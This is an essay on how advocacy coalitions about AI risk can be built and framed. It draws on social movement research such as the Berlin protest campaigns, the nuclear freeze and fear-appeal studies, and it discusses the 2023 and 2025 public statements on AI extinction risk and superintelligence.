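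Trust and commitment help keep a coalition together, but they cannot exist at the start. Van Dyke and Amos report that both develop as partners work with each other. Close work also requires more agreement, however. Van Dyke and Amos describe a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands whose members argued so much about strategy and framing that it struggled to mobilise anyone. Looser alliances can tolerate bigger differences, and the Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) recommends single-issue "coalitions of convenience" for quick mobilisation more than for long-term coordination. Organisers of a very broad coalition therefore have to decide how often members should meet. Frequent meetings may build trust but will also reveal how much members disagree, and without them little will hold the coalition together once the emergency is over.

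### How a broad coalition arranges its frames

Gerhards and Rucht (1991), in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, studied two large protest campaigns in West Berlin, one against a visit by Ronald Reagan in June 1987 and the other against a joint congress of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in September 1988. For each campaign, organisers wrote a leaflet and asked other groups to sign it. They got 140 signatures for the first and 133 for the second, from Christians, Marxists, Turkish women, trade unionists and neighbourhood associations, among others. About 50,000 people marched against Reagan and 80,000 against the IMF and the World Bank.

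Gerhards and Rucht argue that each leaflet had a master frame, an overall interpretation to which groups with different concerns could attach their own. The anti-IMF leaflet traced many problems to one cause, an exploitative world economy that the IMF and World Bank helped to run. These problems included debt and hunger in poor countries, environmental destruction, extra burdens on women, arms exports and unemployment in rich countries. Groups then wrote their own leaflets to connect this account to their usual work, which sociologists call frame bridging. Ecology groups pointed to rainforest that World Bank projects were destroying. Unions argued that indebted countries would buy fewer imports, so jobs at home would be lost. Neighbourhood groups complained that Berliners would have to put up with traffic controls and disrupted trains for the sake of visiting bankers.

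Benford and Snow prefer to reserve "master frame" for a larger frame that several movements adopt. In Chile, for example, the left's master frame in the 1950s and 1960s was about the working class and left out feminism. In the 1980s, a broader frame about a return to democracy could include feminists and many other opponents of the regime.

Gerhards and Rucht proposed that a frame covering a wider range of problems can mobilise more kinds of groups, as long as the links between the problems are plausible. Their own figures give this only mixed support. The anti-IMF frame was broader and featured the environment prominently, while the anti-Reagan frame was mainly about the arms race. The table compares the number of Berlin groups that signed with the number of such groups in a probably incomplete directory of the city's alternative scene.

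| Type of Berlin group | Signed against Reagan | Signed against the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 33 of 42 | 17 of 27 |
| Third World | 12 of 41 | 21 of 37 |
| Women's | 13 of 125 | 22 of 129 |
| Ecological and anti-nuclear | 6 of 73 | 5 of 75 |

Peace groups and Third World groups were most likely to sign when the campaign was about their own subject. More women's groups signed the second campaign, against the IMF, but its broader frame did not attract more ecologists. Nearly all of them stayed away, even though a mention in the leaflet gave them a reason to sign. The anti-IMF campaign also had paid organisers, so even the increase among women's groups may be partly due to staff and money.

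The organisers already knew many of the groups they approached. The anti-Reagan campaign came out of a network that dated from the early 1980s, and its delegates usually met once a month. A working party drafted the leaflet, sent it to the core groups for comments, revised it and then asked a wider circle for support. Endorsements rose from 38 in April 1987 to a final total of 140. Each group decided for itself whether to take part, so joining one campaign did not commit it to the next. When the IMF and the World Bank met in Washington a year after the Berlin congress, about fifty people came to a protest meeting in a church, and a small blockade lasted four minutes. Activists there could have used the same diagnosis, but they had no comparable network.

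David Croteau and Lyndsi Hicks identified a further difficulty in a 2003 study of organisations that worked together on homelessness. They described the frames in a coalition as a pyramid, with individual members' frames at the bottom, organisations' frames in the middle and the coalition's frame at the top. These levels need to be consistent. For instance, if a union's leaders join a campaign about extinction while its members worry about redundancies, the leaders will have to show how the campaign helps with redundancies or expect complaints.

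A coalition can be consistent even if its members give different reasons. In a study of the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, Jeffrey Haydu found that three partners diagnosed the problem differently. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, the WCTU believed that impure food led to drinking, and the National Consumers' League spoke of women's duty to protect the household. Haydu concluded that these differences helped make the coalition broad. It is also unclear how much consistency matters. Polletta and Chen point out in *Narrative and Social Movements* that scholars have more often asserted than tested the claim that clear and coherent frames work better.

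Another solution is to agree on very little. According to MERIP's *The Peace Movement Plans for the Future* (2003), most of the senior antiwar organisers it interviewed after the invasion of Iraq did not want to propose an alternative way of bringing democracy to the Middle East. They feared diluting the simple message "no to war" and doubted their coalitions could agree on a broader platform.

### Two statements about AI

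The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, took the minimal approach in its May 2023 statement on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers and other executives, including Hinton and fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk "a global priority", without naming a culprit or a specific remedy. It is less specific than even "no to war", which told a government what not to do.

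In October 2025 another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement that proposes a remedy. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. A short introduction links the race to build superintelligence to harms including economic redundancy, loss of freedom, national security risks and extinction. The statement is closer to the Berlin leaflets, because people with different worries can all find theirs in it.

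The second list of signatories was politically broader. It included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 members of the public later added their names. But the three company heads who signed in 2023 did not sign this time. An obvious reason is that the demand would have stopped work their companies were doing. It is less clear why the new people signed. The longer list of harms may have helped, but AI had also advanced a great deal in two years, and the organisers had different contacts.

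Neither list was a coalition in itself, because people signed as individuals and did not commit their organisations to joint work. In Berlin, a group's name on the leaflet usually meant that its members or several of its leading figures had decided together to support the march. The AI lists mostly lack the middle layer of organisations in Croteau and Hicks's pyramid. We cannot tell from Bannon's signature whether his audience agrees, or whether anyone will lend the campaign an office.

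A list can also leave out people who would act. Many of Berlin's most militant activists marched without signing, some because they did not want the police to identify them and others because they found the leaflet too moderate.

Signing does show that people are willing to appear in public beside the other names, which may lose them support. *Coalitions as frames*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports survey experiments about an environmental organisation. When respondents learned that it had joined a coalition with a group from a different polarised issue, they were less likely to see it as an environmental organisation, and this reduced their support. The effect was stronger among Republicans. These experiments measured the opinions of people outside the coalition, and a list with both Bannon and Rice might have a different effect, since readers could not easily assign it to one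 party.

The 2023 statement got the attention of governments. Britain's prime minister responded within days and hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. But the statement was a single sentence that contained no commitments, and its signatories divided as soon as they had to consider a particular law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it, OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. The governor vetoed it. By the 2026 midterms, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the statement, were backing opposite sides in the fight over AI rules.

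The United States has not adopted the prohibition the 2025 signatories asked for, and the leading companies have continued to build more capable models. But the demand reappeared in 2026 in the Pro-Human declaration, a longer statement of principles. This shows that the organisers persisted, but not necessarily that the signatories would act together again.

Even in Berlin's well-established network, most of the groups that signed changed from one campaign to the next. Only 47 groups, about a third of each list, signed both leaflets, though the two events were just fifteen months apart. Of the 175 groups that had supported an earlier march against Reagan in 1982, 50 signed again in 1987. The network lasted because delegates from some forty groups kept meeting between campaigns.

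## Does a warning work without a remedy or a reason for hope?

The delegates who kept Berlin's network going had to believe that one more meeting was worth attending. In a 1993 study of the American nuclear disarmament movement, the sociologist Robert Benford found that warnings can weaken that kind of belief, even in the people who give them.

### Severity, urgency and duty

Benford's study is the source of the four kinds of reason described earlier: severity, urgency, efficacy and propriety. Activists, ordinary supporters and recruits developed them as they talked to one another about why they should act. Benford and Snow report that when activists stressed how severe the nuclear threat was and how little time was left, they felt less able to do anything about it, and made up for this by talking at length about duty.

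Severity can make the task look bigger without giving anyone more means to tackle it. A petition looks like a sensible response to a missile base down the road, but a feeble one to the end of civilisation. Urgency rules out slow methods, such as electing different politicians over several years, which are often the only ones open to ordinary people. In the quarry example, severity makes the loss bigger, but severity and urgency together can push the chance of preventing it towards zero.

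A duty to act doesn't depend on the chance of winning. Someone who believes that a decent person must oppose nuclear weapons has a reason to attend a vigil even if it will change nothing. A campaigner who writes "We have two years to prevent extinction" may also need to give readers a reason like this, such as "You will want to be able to tell your children that you tried".

Benford's evidence is about people who were already involved, so it applies more to keeping activists engaged than to recruiting new ones. Somebody who has never thought about AI may not feel any duty to attend a meeting about it.

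A survey from the same period gives some support to all these motives except urgency. Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, asked why people acted on their environmental views but often failed to act on their views about nuclear weapons. They surveyed 140 adults about each issue. Perceived threat helped distinguish the people who acted, but so did knowledge, social influences, a sense of moral responsibility and the belief that the available tactics would work. A single survey can't show whether the beliefs or the actions came first, since people may become more confident in a tactic after trying it.

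### When frightened people look away

Health psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who receive warnings. In the best-known account, Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model, people first judge how serious the danger is and whether it could happen to them. If the danger seems minor or remote, they ignore the warning. If it frightens them, they then ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

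People who think they can do something about a threat try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who think they can't still have to deal with their fear, so they may avoid the subject, decide that the warning is exaggerated or turn against whoever gave it. A reader who hears that AI may kill everyone, and sees no way to help prevent it, might find it comforting to decide that the idea is science fiction.

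*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and several other theories with a meta-analysis, which pooled results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal with those of people who saw something less frightening or nothing at all. The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At that size, the average person who saw the fear appeal was closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

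| Type of fear appeal | Average effect (*d*) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-off action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |

Fear appeals with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of those without. But appeals without them still moved people in the intended direction on average, which contradicts the strong version of the theory, that such appeals backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

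Results varied widely between experiments. In a study of smokers by Wong and Cappella (2009), a fear appeal had no effect on intentions when the efficacy message was weak (−0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (0.81). In an exercise study by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), the fear appeal instead had its largest effect (1.42) on people who received no efficacy message, but that result comes from only 40 people, while each smoking result comes from more than 270.

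Across 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, and the difference of −0.05 could easily be due to chance. Tilly had also expected action to level off well before a threat amounted to annihilation.

The last two rows of the table show that telling people they are personally at risk helps. One breast-cancer experiment did this by giving the odds for women in general and then adding "You also run that risk!" Fear appeals that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. An extinction warning logically includes every reader, but "humanity may lose control of AI" still sounds like a risk to people in general rather than to the reader personally.

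Signing a statement is a one-off action, while keeping a coalition together requires repeated ones, such as going to meetings for years. These studies suggest that fear works better for getting signatures than for keeping members, but the comparison is loose because the repeated actions they covered were things like exercising and giving up smoking.

### Which kind of efficacy?

The 2015 meta-analysis did not distinguish between telling people that the recommended action works and telling them that they can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated the two in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, using 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they had no information about whether it works. Statements about people's own ability made no detectable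 difference, with an effect of 0.29 when present and 0.31 when absent.

Those figures mostly compare different studies, which may have differed in other ways. A stricter test used 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within a frightening message. People who saw the more reassuring version scored 0.79 higher on intentions or behaviour, a large effect. The effect was similar whether that information covered only the remedy (0.73) or also the person's ability to use it (0.81). The evidence on ability is limited, though, because it was varied separately in only one of the 84 manuscripts in the main analysis.

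A campaign for independent testing of AI models could apply this by explaining why testing works, with a message such as "Independent investigators helped to make flying safe, and they could do the same for AI." Campaign emails often tell readers how easy it is to act, as in "Ringing your senator takes two minutes," but a reader who doubts that testing would catch anything has no reason to call.

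It is uncertain how far any of this applies to politics. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined concerned health, and about half of the samples were of people aged 18 to 22. The average effect was only 0.06 for environmental and social topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The low figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no reliable difference between topics, so it could be partly due to chance.

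A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, even if nobody else does. But someone who campaigns for AI testing gets no protection unless many other people campaign too and Congress then passes a law. So when people ask whether a political remedy would work, they are partly asking whether anyone else will join in.

### Anger and group efficacy

Psychologists who study protest call the belief that people can achieve something together "group efficacy". In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!* (2004), Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues proposed that anger at unfair treatment of one's group and the belief that the group can win are separate routes to collective action. Each predicted willingness to protest even after allowing for the other. A meta-analysis by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) found correlations with collective action of about 0.35 for a sense of injustice, 0.34 for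 efficacy and 0.38 for identifying with the group. Feelings of injustice, such as anger, predicted action better than the judgement that something was unfair.

Anger and fear are both unpleasant responses to a threat, but they come with different beliefs. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic judgements about risks, while angry people were about as optimistic as happy people. They attributed this difference to the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger. Frightened people tend to feel that events are uncertain and beyond their control, which is roughly what Benford's activists had convinced themselves of.

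Anger also seems better at producing political action. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues combined an experiment with American election surveys in *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011) and found that anger increased participation more than anxiety did. Daniel Miller and colleagues argued in 2009 that fear can weaken the link between anger and collective action, so a message that arouses both may produce less action than its author hopes. Most research on anger and protest measures what people say they intend to do, which angry people may exaggerate.

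People generally need somebody to be angry with. A leaflet about a data centre can name the developer, and the reader's fear of higher bills can turn into anger at that company. Extinction warnings often attribute the danger to a "race" between companies, or to the technology itself, and it is hard to stay angry at either. Naming the companies and their chief executives would probably motivate more people, but it would also make it much harder to get those executives to sign a joint statement like the one three of them signed in 2023.

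### One gloomy message in 63 countries

The same warning can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 250 researchers tested 11 ways of communicating about climate change on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to share information on social media. They also asked participants to proofread sets of numbers, a tedious task that earned donations to a tree-planting organisation.

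A message about the dire effects of climate change raised people's willingness to share information by 12%, the most of the 11 tested. But it reduced the amount of tree-planting work that people did, which takes more effort than the few seconds needed to share something. It also made climate sceptics, who were the hardest people to win over, less supportive of climate policy.

The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Perhaps people thought the alarming news was worth sharing but that planting a few trees was pointless in the face of a catastrophe. That would fit Witte's model, but participants may also have had less patience for proofreading after reading something depressing. In either case, a campaign that judges its messages by how often people share them would choose the gloomy one, even though it might attract fewer volunteers.

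Other messages did better on other measures. Emphasising that climate change affects people here and now raised belief by 2.3%. Asking participants to write a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%, and in the United States this worked on both the political right and the left. No message increased the tree-planting work. The effects were small and varied between countries. A message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania but lowered it by 5% in Canada, so an AI group that tests a slogan in one country should be careful about using it in another.

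The experiment measured opinions and small individual actions. Nobody had to join an organisation or work with someone they disliked, so the results don't show which message would hold a coalition together.

### Imagining a better society

The experimental case for a positive vision begins with research on which features of an imagined future society make people want the change that would create it. *Collective Futures* (Bain et al., 2013) reports eight studies with 595 people. Participants imagined society in 2050 after it had limited climate change, legalised marijuana, relaxed its abortion laws or given a religious group more power. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology, people's values and people's character. The researchers then compared these ratings with what participants currently supported.

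Participants' expectation that people would become warmer and more moral was the only consistent predictor of support across topics. Expectations about technology and economic development predicted support on only some topics. If this applies to AI, a future in which people look after each other better should attract more support than one with faster computers and cheaper goods. These were correlations, however, and people may expect policies they already like to make others warmer and more moral.

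In a larger survey of more than 6,000 people in 24 countries, Bain and colleagues (2016) found that people were more willing to act on climate change if they thought doing so would produce a more caring community or bring economic and scientific development. This held whether or not they regarded climate change as important. Coalition builders can take encouragement from this, since people might support a remedy for its side benefits without accepting the warning. A resident unconvinced by talk of rogue AI might still want independent testing if it led to safer tools in the local hospital.

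Julian Fernando and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, went further and prompted people to imagine an ideal society. They drew on an older idea that a utopia can lead people to criticise their society, motivate them to change it, or compensate them for living in it by offering a pleasant mental escape. People who more often thought about utopias reported more of all three, including escape. In an experiment, prompting utopian thinking consistently strengthened intentions to criticise and change society.

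The paper's final experiment suggests that utopian thinking motivates people when they imagine the ideal society first and then compare their own society with it, which psychologists call mental contrasting. Someone who imagines only the good future can enjoy it as though it had already arrived, and Heather Kappes and Gabriele Oettingen found in 2011 that positive fantasies about an ideal future left people with less energy. The comparison shows people what is missing and gives them something to do, so a threat can be part of what makes a vision motivating. An AI campaign would therefore follow "every child could have a patient tutor" with an honest account of the AI products that children use today.

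The content of a positive vision also matters. *Greens or Space Invaders* (Fernando and colleagues, 2020) identified two common kinds of utopia, a green one in which people live close to nature and a science-fiction one with advanced technology. The green utopia did more to motivate people to change their own society. Promising a high-tech paradise may therefore be a poor way to win support for AI safeguards. People may expect engineers to deliver such a future without their help, but see a green society as something they would have to build themselves.

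Vivienne Badaan and colleagues reviewed this field in *Imagining Better Societies* (2020) and argued that utopian thinking can increase hope and weaken people's tendency to defend the existing order. Much of their article is a framework for future research, and most of the experiments available to them measured intentions shortly after an exercise.

A recent experiment that also measured behaviour was less encouraging. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of 2050, one after little climate action and the other after ambitious policies. Some parents read a dry policy document. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of someone living in 2050 or of their own child grown up. At the end, they could keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity.

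The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. Donations were 3 to 4 percentage points higher among those who read letters, but that difference could be due to chance. Letters from a parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, perhaps because vivid details gave readers more things to doubt. That could cancel out much of the benefit, since people have little reason to act for a future they consider impossible.

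The experiment tested whether a vivid, personal description of the future works better than a dry one. It did not directly test whether vision works, because the parents who read the policy document also learned about a good future and a bad one. The analysis excluded anyone who had not read both scenarios, which removed more people from the letter groups, so the remaining groups may not have been quite alike. The results differ from those of the megastudy, in which writing a letter to the future did raise policy support, perhaps because working out one's own reasons is more persuasive than reading somebody else's.

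### How clear does a remedy have to be?

All the experiments so far measured the reactions of individuals. Daniel Cress and David Snow (2000), in *The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization*, looked instead at what organisations won. They studied 15 groups of homeless people and their supporters in eight American cities. Thiem, in *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*, sets out their data as a table that records whether each group had each of six advantages:

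- a viable organisation, able to keep meeting and campaigning
- disruptive tactics, such as occupying buildings
- sympathetic allies on the city council
- support from a city agency concerned with homelessness
- a clear diagnosis
- a clear remedy

The table also records four possible gains: representation on bodies such as task forces, resources such as money and office space, rights such as protection from police harassment, and practical relief such as shelter.

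A diagnosis counted as clear if it identified a specific problem and who was responsible, and a remedy did if it specified what should happen. *The Role of Ideas* contrasts two appeals, of which only the complaint about shelter conditions would count as clear.

Cress and Snow then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with a result. Suppose two groups both won representation and had the same advantages, but only one used disruptive tactics. The researcher concludes that disruption made no difference in that combination and drops disruption from it. Repeating this for every pair of successful groups leaves a few short combinations. The researcher also checks that no unsuccessful group had any of them.

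The groups that won representation were viable organisations with a clear diagnosis and a clear remedy, but these strengths were not enough on their own. Groups with allies on the council succeeded with disruptive tactics, while groups in cities with a supportive agency succeeded with quieter ones. The routes to resources, rights and relief varied, but viable organisations and clear frames were important across the study, even though no single advantage guaranteed success. An AI group with a precise demand but no organisation is therefore unlikely to achieve much through the demand alone.

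Fifteen cases are very few for this method. Six advantages that are either present or absent give 64 possible combinations, so at least 49 had no group. If Cress and Snow had judged one group's remedy vague instead of clear, the recipes might have changed.

Causation may also run the other way, since a group that meets regularly has more time to work out what it wants. In *Mobilization at the Margins*, an earlier paper on the same number of homeless groups, Cress and Snow found that benefactor organisations influenced whether the groups were viable and which tactics they used. A benefactor might also help a group write a clearer demand, in which case the clear demand would partly reflect good connections.

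Scholars had often assumed that the best frames specify the problem, the culprit and the remedy, but Francesca Polletta and M. Kai Ho argued in *Frames and Their Consequences* (2006) that ambiguous frames can do better. Polletta's research on the sit-ins of 1960, in which Black students in the American South occupied segregated lunch counters, provides an example. Students often described the protests as spontaneous, although many had involved planning. Their stories left it unclear how the action had started or who had decided on it, so listeners could imagine the same thing happening on their own campus and could join in without first learning a strategy.

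The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different outcomes. City officials cannot grant a request they don't understand, so clarity helps a group bargaining for a seat on a task force. A student deciding whether to join a sit-in doesn't need a full account of the remedy, and a detailed one might include something the student disagrees with. Ambiguity has similar advantages for organisations deciding whether to join a coalition.

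But an ambiguous message does little to resolve the doubts that Witte's model describes. The students who heard about the sit-ins had a vague story about how the protests began, but they knew exactly what to do next, which was to sit down at a lunch counter and ask for service. They also knew that other students had already done it. Partners in an AI campaign could likewise disagree about which danger is worst, as long as they all know which vote they are trying to win and have some reason to think they can win it.

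## What happened to earlier movements that warned of catastrophe?

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze organized its supporters to win votes on the proposal, first in western Massachusetts and then across much of the country. It combined a vivid danger with a remedy that could be stated in one sentence. In 1982 it helped bring what was then the largest political rally in American history to New York's Central Park, but by the end of 1984 it was in decline. The climate movement has lasted much longer, and in the 2000s some of its leaders decided to talk less about disaster and more about jobs.

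### The Nuclear Freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, spoke to American peace groups that already wanted their country to stop making nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that she told them most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop too. The campaign therefore demanded that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg had also wanted to oppose military intervention abroad, but she dropped the idea.

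The condition that both sides must stop answered an old objection. Meyer's *How to Save the World* explains that governments had found it fairly easy to defeat earlier campaigns by making people more afraid of nuclear-armed enemies than of nuclear war.

The nuclear freeze movement's founding document warned that the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour, according to Bradford Martin's chapter *Calling to Halt*. People also had other reasons to be afraid. Ronald Reagan's administration was expanding the nuclear arsenal, and one defence official claimed that Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

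The first ballots were in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts backed a nuclear freeze. The same region supported Reagan for president (Kleidman, 1994, *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*), so the demand clearly appealed to people outside the peace movement. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings endorsed it. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people attended the Central Park rally. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. About 18 million people across the country voted on it, 60% of them in favour.

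Wittner lists a broad range of organisations that endorsed the freeze, including the Roman Catholic Church, the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America, 25 national unions, and associations of nurses, paediatricians and school administrators. Many of them had never taken a position on defence before. Fundamentalist denominations were the main religious groups that did not endorse the freeze. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear policies, yet would support a freeze under the right conditions.

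Local groups connected the nuclear freeze to their neighbours' concerns. In Lincoln, Nebraska, they linked military spending to cuts in farm programmes. In West Virginia, which had few military contracts to lose, they published a "Jobs with Peace" budget. Groups in Berlin later took a similar approach with the leaflet against the IMF.

Organisers disagreed about whether to promise such benefits on the ballot itself. In California, Harold Willens, a businessman who funded the campaign there, removed a line about spending the savings on social needs because polls suggested it could lose the campaign nearly 10% of the vote. The measure passed 52% to 48%. New Jersey's question promised to spend the savings on human services and tax cuts, and Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* records that 66% voted for it. The two results are a poor test of the wording because the states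 differed in other ways and Reagan's officials had toured California to oppose the measure.

### Why the Freeze declined

In May 1983, after 42 hours of debate, the House of Representatives approved a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding, and Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, judged the result more political than substantive. Reagan's supporters had also added a condition that would cancel any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). A few weeks later both houses of Congress approved money for a new long-range missile, the MX. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan was re-elected and never negotiated a freeze.

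Many scholars think politicians absorbed the demand for a freeze. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, argues that American government offers dissenters so many ways to take part that it splits and co-opts their movements. Conservatives in Congress wrote their own "freeze", which would begin only after both sides had made large reductions. A politician could vote for some kind of freeze and also for new missiles. Kleidman cites sympathetic critics who thought the campaign's staff had in effect let politicians take over its leadership.

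Another possibility is that the threat eased. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. In March 1983 he proposed a defence against missiles, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", and spoke of a future in which people's safety would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. He used this positive vision against the people who had raised the alarm. Meyer argues that protest declines once institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they solve it.

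But the danger had not eased. In September 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and in December the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock a minute closer to midnight. The two governments did not resume talks on nuclear arms for more than another year. An easing threat could therefore explain the decline only if people felt safer despite having little reason to.

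Commitment to the freeze was also shallow. The campaign's own leaders described public support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". In one poll, 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but roughly the same share opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Kleidman estimates that the campaign had 1,800 local chapters with 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers. Even the higher figure is only about one volunteer for every 150 people who voted for a freeze in 1982. Most of the churches and unions had endorsed a demand, which committed them to much less than joint work would have.

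Support for the freeze in polls averaged 72% in 1983, almost the same as in 1982, so the decline was in action and organisation more than in opinion. The most convincing explanation is that Congress took up the issue, and people who agreed with the freeze but had done little for it could easily conclude that it was being dealt with. News coverage also fell sharply after 1983.

Martin also blames the campaign's moderation. Forsberg wanted it to be "very middle class", and it had no militant wing to press politicians when they weakened the resolution. But a more militant campaign would probably have won fewer endorsements from churches and professional bodies.

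What remained of the freeze campaign merged in 1987 with SANE, an older disarmament group, and the combined organisation later became Peace Action. Marullo (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, used surveys from 1988 and 1992 to show that American peace groups moved from the freeze towards broader and more radical frames as the movement shrank. The narrow demand for a freeze had helped recruit millions of people, but Marullo suggests that the broader frames helped to keep organisations going between surges of protest.

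### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched it. Nuclear freeze groups had obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, expecting a surge of support. Conservatives feared viewers would panic.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports national telephone surveys conducted on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. The film did not transform people's views on weapons or nuclear war. Communications to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups also showed no new wave of activism. The one surprise was that some people rallied behind Reagan.

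Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. People had become less confident that they would survive a nuclear war and that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes also appeared in people who had not watched it, probably because of the weeks of publicity.

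Schofield and Pavelchak's results only partly fit the theory that frightened people turn away when they feel powerless. Their participants felt less able to help, as Benford's activists had, but said they would do more. Both studies can be right, because Schofield and Pavelchak measured intentions, while Crossen and colleagues looked for signs of action.

The film proposed no way to prevent nuclear war, and the White House communications director complained about the omission. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC's viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this view had been the basis of American policy for decades. Almost anyone can endorse a warning that comes without a demand, and in this case the administration used one to defend the policy the Freeze wanted to change.

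Some people credit the film with much more. The television producer David Craig has written a book on how it helped to end the Cold War. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After, rethinking war and nuclear weapons* (2023), he emphasises that a drama could reach more people than news programmes did. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film had left him "greatly depressed", and Overpeck links it to his order to speed up research on missile defence. Yet Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, because he still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe.

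### What the Freeze may have changed

Wittner argues that the Freeze achieved more than it seemed to. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement earlier presidents negotiated, but he softened his language within weeks of senators announcing a freeze resolution in March 1982. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met Western disarmament campaigners and said he had absorbed some of their conclusions. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles.

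The change in Reagan's language is the best evidence of the Freeze's influence because it followed the pressure so closely, although he also faced large protests in Europe. The treaties are harder to credit to the Freeze, since by then the movement was shrinking and Gorbachev had transformed the negotiations. Supporters of Reagan's military build-up say that its cost forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Meyer accepts that these causes are difficult to separate and recommends looking for partial results, such as the United States building fewer MX missiles than planners had proposed. By that measure, the Freeze probably had some effect, even though it never won its demand and its coalition did not last.

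### Climate campaigners turn to jobs

In 2004 Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus published *The Death of Environmentalism*, an essay based on interviews with leaders of the American environmental movement. They argued that these leaders treated climate change as a pollution problem with technical remedies, such as emissions limits and more efficient cars, and offered the public little to hope for. They pointed out that Martin Luther King's famous speech was called "I have a dream", not "I have a nightmare". They wanted environmentalists to join unions and businesses in campaigning for investment in clean energy.

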